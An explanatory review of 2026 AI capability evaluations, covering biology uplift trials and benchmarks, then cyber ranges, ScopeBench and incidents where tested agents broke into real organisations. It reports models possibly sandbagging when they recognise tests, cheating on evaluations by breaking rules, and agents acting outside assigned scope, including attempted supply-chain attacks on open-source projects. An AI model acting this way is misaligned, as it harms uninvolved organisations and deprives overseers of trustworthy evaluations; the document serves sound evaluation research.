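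Evaluators still use the older kinds of test in altered form. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October for a life-sciences model, lists the open-ended ProtocolQA, a troubleshooting benchmark, a test of biorisk knowledge and a virology test in which the model selects several answers. It also lists newer tests in which the model must predict biological results, such as how a protein will function. SecureBio still uses the VCT in its own assessments. In a 2026 report on an unreleased model, SecureBio found that the model scored higher on the VCT than any it had tested before, so the test still had room for higher scores at that point.

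These tests now have much less influence on the rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has separate sets of evaluations for the High and Critical biological thresholds. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that scores on the High-level tests fell slightly compared with GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI still rated both GPT-6.2 models High. The open question was whether they were Critical, which in OpenAI's 2025 framework meant enabling experts to develop highly dangerous new threats, or completing the work of creating a threat without human intervention. OpenAI decided they were not, but it had begun to prepare for a model that would be. Anthropic has also turned its attention to new threats, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons.

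Multiple-choice questions about known procedures are of little use for testing whether a model can create a new threat, because that requires something that is not in any answer key. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several of the replacements. One is Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. With so few results, each one changes the score by almost five percentage points. Another is EUREKA-Bench, in which the model invents methods for making predictions in computational biology, and OpenAI grades their accuracy and novelty. OpenAI calls the result "a useful proxy" for scientific creativity, which might lead to threats that nobody has anticipated.

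An outside group, Sequitur Research, gave GPT-6.2 Astra a simulated laboratory project that would take several weeks in reality. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from its mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. This covers far more of the work than a question about a single error. The simulation also assumed a well-equipped laboratory, which is among the things sceptics think an attacker would lack. OpenAI had not yet decided what result would indicate a concerning amount of uplift, so the simulation can inform the company's judgement, but nobody can say whether the model passed or failed.

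The outside evaluators disagreed about how far the model had advanced. Sequitur Research found large improvements, according to thezvi. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that some scores had risen and others had fallen, with no distinct step change. OpenAI asked two experts in pandemic science to draw dangerous ideas out of the model with simple, open-ended prompts, and they concluded that it struggled to combine known concepts into new threats.

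In thezvi's view, the best explanation is that the model recognised the tests and held back. OpenAI's own card reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being evaluated. If the model did hold back, its low scores could not rule out dangerous capabilities. But the evidence is circumstantial. The evaluators gave the model very different tasks, and a model can improve at planning laboratory work without becoming better at inventing threats, so the mixed results would not be surprising even if it had tried its best every time.

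Once a model is rated High, the decision to release it depends more on its safeguards than on its biology scores. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, about three weeks before the public release. SecureBio's most consequential finding came from a benchmark that asks a model for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous DNA orders. OpenAI's production system has separate classifiers that block dangerous requests. When OpenAI turned these off, an early variant of the model rarely refused, although earlier models had refused under similar conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

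A refusal rate is also an imperfect proxy for whether a determined attacker could get help, because attackers can reword their requests until one works. OpenAI acknowledged that both GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around refusals) and adjusted what the models would refuse. According to thezvi, this only partly solved the problem.

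## Two trials of AI help for novices that measured different outcomes

Multiple-choice biology tests measure what a model can do by itself, but OpenAI's High threshold concerns how much a model helps novices. To measure that directly, researchers have to give some novices a model and compare their performance with that of novices without one. Two teams published such studies in February 2026. Their participants used the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In one study, novices with models answered biology questions far more accurately than novices with only the internet. In the other, novices with models were no more likely than those without to complete a series of laboratory tasks.

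### Answering questions

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, used eight sets of questions relevant to biosecurity, including LAB-Bench and the virology test VCT. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between using models and using only the internet, so each person's results with and without models could be compared. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks that involved writing code, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Only the programmers were randomly assigned in this study, although a commentary, *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), calls both of the February studies randomised trials.

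Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They also give the underlying rates, about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, which make a ratio of about 3.5. The larger figure seems to be a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Multiplying the odds for 5% by 4.16 and converting back to a percentage gives roughly the rate they report:

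$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 4.16 \approx 0.22, \qquad \frac{0.22}{1 + 0.22} \approx 18\%$$

So "4.16 times as accurate" overstates the result a little. The improvement is still large, although novices with models got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong. (Several of the tests use the VCT's all-or-nothing scoring.)

On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, compared with about 22% for expert virologists without models. On a similar test about human pathogens, the novices' score rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, against 31.0% for experts. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, experts scored 32.5% and novices with models 25.3%. Experts with models might have scored higher still, so these comparisons do not show that novices had caught up with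 experts in general.

The models often did better without the novices. On the molecular biology test, a model working alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices with models. On LAB-Bench it scored 60.5%, compared with 42.2% for the novices. Novices probably lost some marks by asking poor questions or rejecting good answers, since those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. A developer that tests only the model may therefore overestimate how much it would help a novice.

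The pattern was different on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. Novices with models scored 27.8%, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is more valuable on open-ended questions. But the researchers stopped collecting data for this exam early because a few participants had found its questions posted in full online, so this result is weaker evidence than the others.

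### Working in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported a trial of practical work instead. Active Site, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities in biology, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

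Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks that resemble parts of the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. Participants had to find a procedure, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work without human help. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from. The models ran without safety classifiers.

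Before the work started, the researchers registered a primary endpoint, the outcome by which they would judge the trial. To meet it, a participant had to complete all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only nine people did, four of the 77 with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. With two more completions, the model group would have had the higher rate.

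### Different verdicts from the same trial

The researchers also looked at individual tasks and how far people got with each one. The table shows how the result depends on which outcome is measured. *P* is the probability of a difference at least this favourable to the models if they had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if *P* is below 0.05.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Comparison |
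|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | *P* = 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | *P* = 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | *P* = 0.025 |
| Success on a typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 times as likely with models (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Progress through the steps of the last four tasks | Ahead at 21 of 22 steps | Ahead at 1 step | 81% to 96% probability that models helped, depending on the task |

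A reader could quote the paper accurately and conclude from the first row alone that models did not help, or from the third row alone that they did.

The third row is weaker evidence than its *P* value suggests. It leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. That risk looks small here because the exclusions were almost equal (13 people with models and 12 without). A bigger problem is that Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately. If models had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, at least one test would still be significant about 19% of the time. However, the model group also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts, which is further evidence that models helped with that task.

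Hong and colleagues decided to calculate the estimate in the fourth row after seeing how few people had finished. They used a statistical model that combines results from all five tasks and allows for differences in participants' ability, so that success on one task counts as some evidence about the others. For the primary endpoint, they estimated that AI help made completion 1.32 times as likely, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, whereas the simple comparison of completion rates had given 0.79. The estimated effect on the same outcome therefore changed from slightly harmful to slightly helpful when the analysis took the other tasks into account.

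The steps counted in the last row depend on one another, so the result is not 21 separate successes. A person who never starts a task counts as having failed every step in it, so a group in which more people start will tend to be ahead at each later step. The result does suggest that models helped novices get started. Whether this matters depends on how much time an attacker has. Someone who gets most of the way in eight weeks has still made nothing, but might use the same head start to finish if they had a year.

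Active Site published the success rates for each task, which help explain why the primary endpoint slightly favoured the internet group. About 18% of the model group produced the virus, compared with 12% of the internet group, or roughly 14 people against nine. For assembling DNA, the rates were 16% and 18%. The primary endpoint required a person to do both and also grow cells. More people in the model group produced the virus, but fewer of them had also assembled the DNA. With so few people involved, these differences could easily be due to chance.

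The researchers had good reason to make the full sequence their primary endpoint, because a person who fails any of the three tasks cannot make a virus. It was the outcome closest to the danger, but so few people succeeded that it could show very little. Growing cells gave a much clearer comparison, but it is an ordinary laboratory skill, far from making a weapon. Because the researchers had committed to the full sequence in advance, they could not later present the more favourable cell result as the main finding.

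### What forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran before the trial's results were in. The institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what percentage of novices would complete the core tasks. The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group. At 27%, about 21 of the 77 people with models would have succeeded, but only four did.

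Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. Virologists may have underestimated how hard their own routine work is for a beginner. However, their medians imply that models would make success only 1.3 times as likely, which is close to the trial's pooled estimate of 1.42. The medians for all forecasters imply a ratio of 2.25, which is still inside the trial's 95% interval. The trial therefore did not rule out the relative improvement they expected, although it clearly contradicted their expectation that many novices would succeed.

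The institute also asked how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without. Given that result, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would roughly double to 0.7%. They regarded the trial as relevant to the risk but expected most of the improvement in the laboratory not to carry over, which makes sense given everything else an attacker would have to do. These estimates are judgements, and the forecasters had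 just been wrong about the trial itself.

### An earlier pilot with ten people

A smaller laboratory study had seemed more favourable to the models. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five used only the internet. All ten had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three people with the model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one person without it.

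Four people succeeded on the first attempt. If the model had made no difference to who succeeded, a random split would still have put at least three of them in the model group about 26% of the time. By the paper's count, the gap narrowed after a second attempt, to four of five people with the model and three of five with the internet. But the paper describes only two successes in the internet group, one on each attempt. Experts also helped people who got stuck, so success did not always mean that someone had managed with the model or the internet alone.

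Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that tests of statistical significance are unsuitable for studies like this, because people differ too much and the groups will usually be too small. They would prefer researchers to record in detail where people get stuck and how they use the model. While preparing the study, for example, they found that a version of ChatGPT with video and audio often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. A completion rate would not have revealed this. But observations of ten people cannot show how often such mistakes cause people to fail, so they can't replace a larger trial, only complement it.

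The two laboratory studies also had opposite problems with difficulty. At Los Alamos, enough people succeeded without the model that the researchers considered the task too easy to reveal much uplift. They recommended tasks that almost nobody in the internet group could complete. The core sequence in Active Site's trial came close to meeting that condition, but almost nobody in the model group could complete it either. A task can detect an effect only if the model enables a reasonable number of people to finish it.

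### Why the two studies disagree

Safeguards are unlikely to explain the difference between the February studies. The models in the laboratory trial had no safety classifiers. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study did face safeguards, but 89.6% of those with models gave no sign of having trouble with them. Any effect of the safeguards should also have reduced the models' benefit in that study, yet it found a larger benefit than the laboratory trial did.

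Low statistical power is part of the explanation. Power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but only 6.6% of the internet group completed the task. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. But chance probably does not account for the whole difference between the studies, because the interval for the laboratory result ends at 2.62, below the roughly 3.5-fold rise in accuracy on the written questions.

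The most common explanation is hands-on skill, which sceptics of AI-enabled bioweapons say a model cannot teach in words. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* points out that AI helps less if the hard part of making a weapon is this skill rather than finding information. The laboratory trial offers some support for this. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

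But hands-on difficulty by itself does not explain why models failed to help. Suppose a novice succeeds only by finding the right information, with probability *k*, and then carrying out the work correctly, with probability *h*. If a model changes only *k*, its uplift is

$$\frac{k_{\text{model}} \times h}{k_{\text{internet}} \times h} = \frac{k_{\text{model}}}{k_{\text{internet}}}$$

The hands-on part, *h*, cancels out of the ratio. If *h* is 30% and models raise *k* from 5% to 17%, the success rate rises from 1.5% to 5.1%, which is still 3.4 times as high. Difficult handwork does make success rare, which makes an effect harder to detect. The ratio shrinks if the internet already provides most of the information people need. If *k* rises only from 80% to 90%, the success rate rises from 24% to 27%, which is about 1.1 times as high. The ratio also shrinks if the model's information is wrong.

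The results for individual tasks do not fit the hands-on explanation well either. Growing cells requires sterile technique and a trained eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group succeeded at it, and models seemed to help more with this task than with any other. Models did not improve the success rate for assembling DNA, although an important part of that task is done on a computer.

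In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the DNA task in November 2026 for SecureBio and RAND, comparing participants' laboratory notebooks with their conversations with the models. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 people in the model group requested the right materials and 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had the right plan but failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right pieces with a suitable method in their final attempts. If only those 29 could have succeeded, the success rate at the hands-on stage was as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

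Models had often given incorrect advice about this choice, so some people who seemed to lack practical skill had been following a bad plan. The reanalysis covers only the model group, so it does not show whether people using only the internet made more or fewer such mistakes. People who used the wrong DNA might also have failed with the right DNA. Still, the reanalysis weakens the view that a lack of hands-on skill was the main obstacle. The result might also differ with newer models, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the most serious mistakes and answered badly written questions better.

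Novices may also have used the models poorly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a sample or an instrument can help a model diagnose a problem. Over time, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. All participants had four hours of training in using models, which may not have been enough. However, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is evidence against the idea that novices simply needed to use the models more, but they may still have needed to ask better questions.

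Models working alone outscored Zhang and colleagues' participants, which indicates that poor use affected this trial too, but the participants still improved greatly. Some of them had experience in testing or prompting models, and the coding group had technical skills that many of the laboratory participants may have lacked. On one coding task involving DNA fragments, people with models scored 77.8% and people without them 16.7%. The laboratory participants had struggled to get good advice on choosing DNA from the same generation of models. This suggests that a model's value depends heavily on who uses it, though the comparison isn't proof because the tasks were different.

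The internet groups in the two studies also had very different chances of success. The answers to the VCT's questions are not online, so people using only the internet were unlikely to do well. The laboratory tasks used standard techniques, and people could find written procedures and videos for many of them. In the formula above, *k* was already low in the VCT's internet group and may have been fairly high in the laboratory study's.

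One of Zhang and colleagues' tests supports this explanation. For a long virology task, they gave everyone a published paper that described the underlying method. People without models scored 58.2% and people with models scored 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper removed much of the models' advantage, because participants no longer had to find the key information. The instructions accidentally omitted a section and some models refused to help, so the evidence is imperfect. But it shows that the benefit could disappear when both groups started with the right document, even in a study of written tasks with a large average effect.

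The internet baseline, incorrect advice and low statistical power together explain the gap better than hands-on skill alone, though the evidence does not show how much each contributed. A new laboratory trial with 2026 models would help, but none appears to have been published by mid-November. The forecasters expected only 7% of the model group to complete the core tasks in such a repeat, slightly more than the 5.2% in 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues' findings suggest that this forecast could be too low, but the study assessed the newer models' advice, not whether novices could carry it out.

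### Novices or trained biologists

Some critics think both studies tested the wrong people. Trained biologists know what to ask, can recognise a bad answer and already have some laboratory skills, so they will probably be able to use a model for dangerous work before novices can. If so, a developer that waited for novices to succeed before adding safeguards would act too late. The critics also point out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate training, and that the FBI attributed the American anthrax letters of 2001 to a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory.

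The main reply is that there are far more novices than trained biologists. Suppose that one person in a million would carry out a mass attack if they could. A country of 300 million people, 200,000 of them with doctorates in biology, would have about 300 would-be attackers without a doctorate and 0.2 with one. A trained biologist would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose the same danger.

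This argument implies that novices matter, but also that a novice trial can rule out little. If a model raised each trained attacker's chance of success by five percentage points, the expected number of successful attacks would rise by 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. Raising each of the 300 novices' chances by one in 30,000 would have the same effect, and no trial with 153 participants could detect a change that small. The calculation also assumes that biologists are no more likely than anyone else to want to carry out an attack with a pathogen, but people who mean to use biological weapons may seek out training. Finally, it assumes that novices have some chance of success, but most might fail at something the trial left out, such as obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory.

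People between these two groups may be the most worrying. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology could benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They also far outnumber people with doctorates. Hong and colleagues checked whether prior experience in biology changed the effect of AI help on participants' attempts to grow cells and found no clear sign that it did (*P* = 0.27). But 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale, so the check mostly compared people with little experience to people with slightly more, and it provides almost no evidence about graduates who have spent a year in a laboratory.

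Trained researchers may not gain much from AI in the laboratory either. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it with laboratory work. The report concerns ordinary research, though, and a dangerous project might depend on one missing piece of knowledge that a model could supply.

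A trial with experts would be harder to run. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the laboratory trial, writes in a post for the research organisation METR that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, that success in original research is harder to define than success with an established procedure, and that such work needs stricter oversight. Experts also differ more from one another. Researchers could reduce that problem by having each expert do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, in random order. They could then compare each expert's two results and would not need two evenly matched groups. Repeating the existing trial with recent biology graduates would be easier and would test the group that the review considers likely to benefit more.

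The right population to study also depends on the decision the results are meant to inform. The laboratory trial matches OpenAI's High threshold reasonably well, and Righetti agrees that the trial directly addressed only the risk from novices. But OpenAI already treats its leading models as High, and a trial of undergraduates following established procedures could not show whether any of them reaches the Critical threshold, for example by helping experts create new threats.

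## Practice hacking tasks and what happened on real systems

Evaluators of hacking ability can build a computer network, let a model attack it and see whether the attack works, whereas nobody can check a biology score against an actual attack with a pathogen. In 2026, the hacking evaluators also got unplanned evidence when models under test attacked real organisations.

Hacking evaluations are meant to estimate how much damage a model could do to a real organisation that is defending itself. Evaluators use short puzzles, tasks timed against human experts, and simulated company networks. The simulated networks come closest to the conditions of a real attack and take the most work to build.

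### Puzzles and timed tasks

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the evaluator hides a string of characters, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model succeeds if it submits the right string. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

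A flag makes scoring quick and objective, but the format removes much of what makes an attack difficult. The model can rely on there being something to find, has one clear goal, and usually gets immediate feedback on whether it has reached it. Nobody is watching for intruders, so conspicuous activity carries no penalty. An attacker in a real company's network has to work out which machines matter, may be looking for a weakness that does not exist, and can lose all access by setting off an alarm.

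Evaluators can also convert success rates into a length of time. They record how long human experts need for each task, then fit a curve to the model's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here *t* is the experts' time, *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. With a horizon of one hour and *k* equal to 1, a model would complete 80% of tasks that take an expert 15 minutes and 20% of those that take four hours. The formula gives the same curve as item response theory, with human time in place of difficulty. AISI reports that the length of tasks models can complete in its narrow suite has been doubling every few months, and that recent models have exceeded its earlier trends. Hours are easier to understand than percentages, but they still measure performance on puzzles with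 a clear goal and no defenders.

### A company network in 32 steps

AISI built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, to test whether models can combine many skills in one long attack. The model starts by exploring the network and has to end by stealing data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and AISI estimates it would take a human about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators score progress by the milestones a model reaches, so an unfinished attempt still earns partial credit. AISI also reports the average number of steps completed.

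In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The following month, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With only ten attempts each, the newer version would lead by at least this much about 18% of the time even if the two were equally good.

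The puzzles had not distinguished Mythos Preview so clearly. On the easier "apprentice" tasks, it scored above 85%, roughly level with Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, as UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* points out. Part of the explanation may be arithmetical. If a model completes each step with probability *p*, and a single failure ends the attempt, its chance of completing all 32 is

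$$p^{32}$$

This is about 3% when *p* is 0.90, 27% when it is 0.96 and 52% when it is 0.98. Models can retry a failed step, so real success rates fall less steeply as *p* drops, but differences too small to notice on single tasks can still decide whether a long attack succeeds. Partial credit is also a poor guide to danger, because an intruder who gets stuck after 22 steps has not stolen the data.

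A failure on a simulated network can mislead too. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the office part of the network. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it access to the network. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have triggered alerts, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. But the model was still making progress when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so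 a higher limit would probably have produced a better score.

### A harder network

AISI also warned in April that networks without defences would soon be so easy that they could no longer distinguish the best models. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Zero Energy simulates a fictional research company with much stronger security, and its designers did not plant a route to the goal.

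On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, 2026). Although the test was new, it could already distinguish the two Astra models only by time and cost.

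Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off one Windows security feature because that feature did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that the models began from "a position of assumed compromise". The result is therefore much stronger evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of their ability to get into one. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

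Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which helped AISI review the network's design, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought Zero Energy might be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Real companies have staff who respond to alarms, but many also have old, neglected machines, and Zero Energy had neither. The score could therefore overstate or understate the danger to a particular company. The novice trials measured how much models help people with biology tasks, but AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

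### Staying within the assigned targets

A professional who tests a company's security has permission to attack only certain systems. Attacking any others can be a crime, even if it leads to the flag. A scoring program that checks only for the right flag gives full marks whether or not the attack was permitted.

In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations at least some of the time. It defined cheating as breaking an explicit rule or going outside the assigned limits to complete the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Successful cheating makes the score unreliable, because the model gets credit for a skill it may not have used. But cheating can also take considerable skill, so discarding those runs might hide a different danger.

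*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured capability and obedience to limits separately. It used 30 hacking tasks that a model could complete only by doing something forbidden. In one, the agent looks for a code in a restricted helpdesk ticket, but it can read the ticket only by reassigning it, which the instructions rule out. Eight models attempted every task both with and without restrictions. Their success without restrictions measured capability, and any success under restrictions meant that the model had broken them.

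But a failed run did not prove that the model had followed the restrictions. It might have broken them and still not found the flag, or found the flag and not submitted it. Caldwell and colleagues therefore had another AI model read the logs of the failed runs. Across 1,440 restricted runs, checking for the flag found 227 violations, and reading the logs found 331 more. But when an expert checked 50 of the runs that the AI reader had marked as violations, only 36 contained a real one. If the same proportion holds for all 331, about 240 were real, and the flag check alone missed roughly half of all violations.

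Claude Opus 4.8 solved 81.1% of the unrestricted tasks and stayed within the rules in 70.0% of restricted runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 71.1% but stayed within the rules in only 34.4% of restricted runs. The model with the highest compliance rate, 86.7%, solved only 12.2% of the unrestricted tasks, so it may have complied partly because it could not reach the forbidden systems. The restricted runs probably overstate how often models would break rules in ordinary work, where there is usually a permitted way to finish the job.

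### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations. Also in late July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during its own tests, after a configuration error left a testing environment connected to the internet. In September, the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes all of these incidents.

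On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reported that an agent had acted without permission on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to attack through an open-source project and contacted its maintainer. According to the technical report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the attempts failed and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

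AISI had given these agents internet access to make their working conditions closer to a human attacker's. It had also switched off the classifiers that block hacking. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. According to OpenAI, AISI identified this omission as a possible cause of the behaviour. Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" given this setup. That is a fair criticism of the test, but it does not make the behaviour harmless, since companies that deploy agents will also write incomplete instructions.

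OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing, according to CyberScoop. In October AISI described security changes to its evaluations. AISI ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access and monitored the models separately to keep them within bounds, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere are evidence of capability, and in one respect better evidence than any simulation, because the victims had not built their systems as exercises and no evaluator had arranged for an attack to be possible. After these incidents, it is hard to argue that models can hack only practice networks.

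They do not establish how often a model would succeed, because nobody has published a count of the organisations that agents tried and failed to enter. Let *q* be the chance that one attempt works. The chance of at least one break-in over *n* independent attempts is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If *q* is only 1%, 300 attempts will produce at least one break-in about 95% of the time, so a successful attack shows little more than that *q* is above zero. The incidents also cannot show whether a model with a higher score on The Last Ones is more dangerous in practice. Testing that would require comparing several models against similar real targets, but these models had different targets and different instructions.

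### Counting the behaviour in simulation

AISI turned the incidents into a test it could repeat safely. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) generated 100 scenarios in which a model faces a difficult hacking challenge, previous attempts have failed, and internet access seems to be available by accident. Other AI models simulated the computers, websites and people. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker puts malicious code into software that the target uses. The researchers counted how often a model completed such an attack against an open-source project outside its assigned targets.

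GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Souly and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds for these scenarios, because some runs used up their budget early. Part of the increase may therefore reflect ability, as a weaker model might attack if it got far enough but run out of budget first. The rates don't estimate how often the models would do this in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke the behaviour and switched off the safeguards that would probably have blocked much of it.

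GPT-6 Astra completed far fewer attacks when its instructions included a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the ten scenarios that had most often provoked attacks in early testing, it completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs without that sentence and in 4 of 49 with it. Caldwell and colleagues had found no consistent difference between casual and formal statements of the same limits. Together, the two studies suggest that spelling out the limits matters more than stating them formally.

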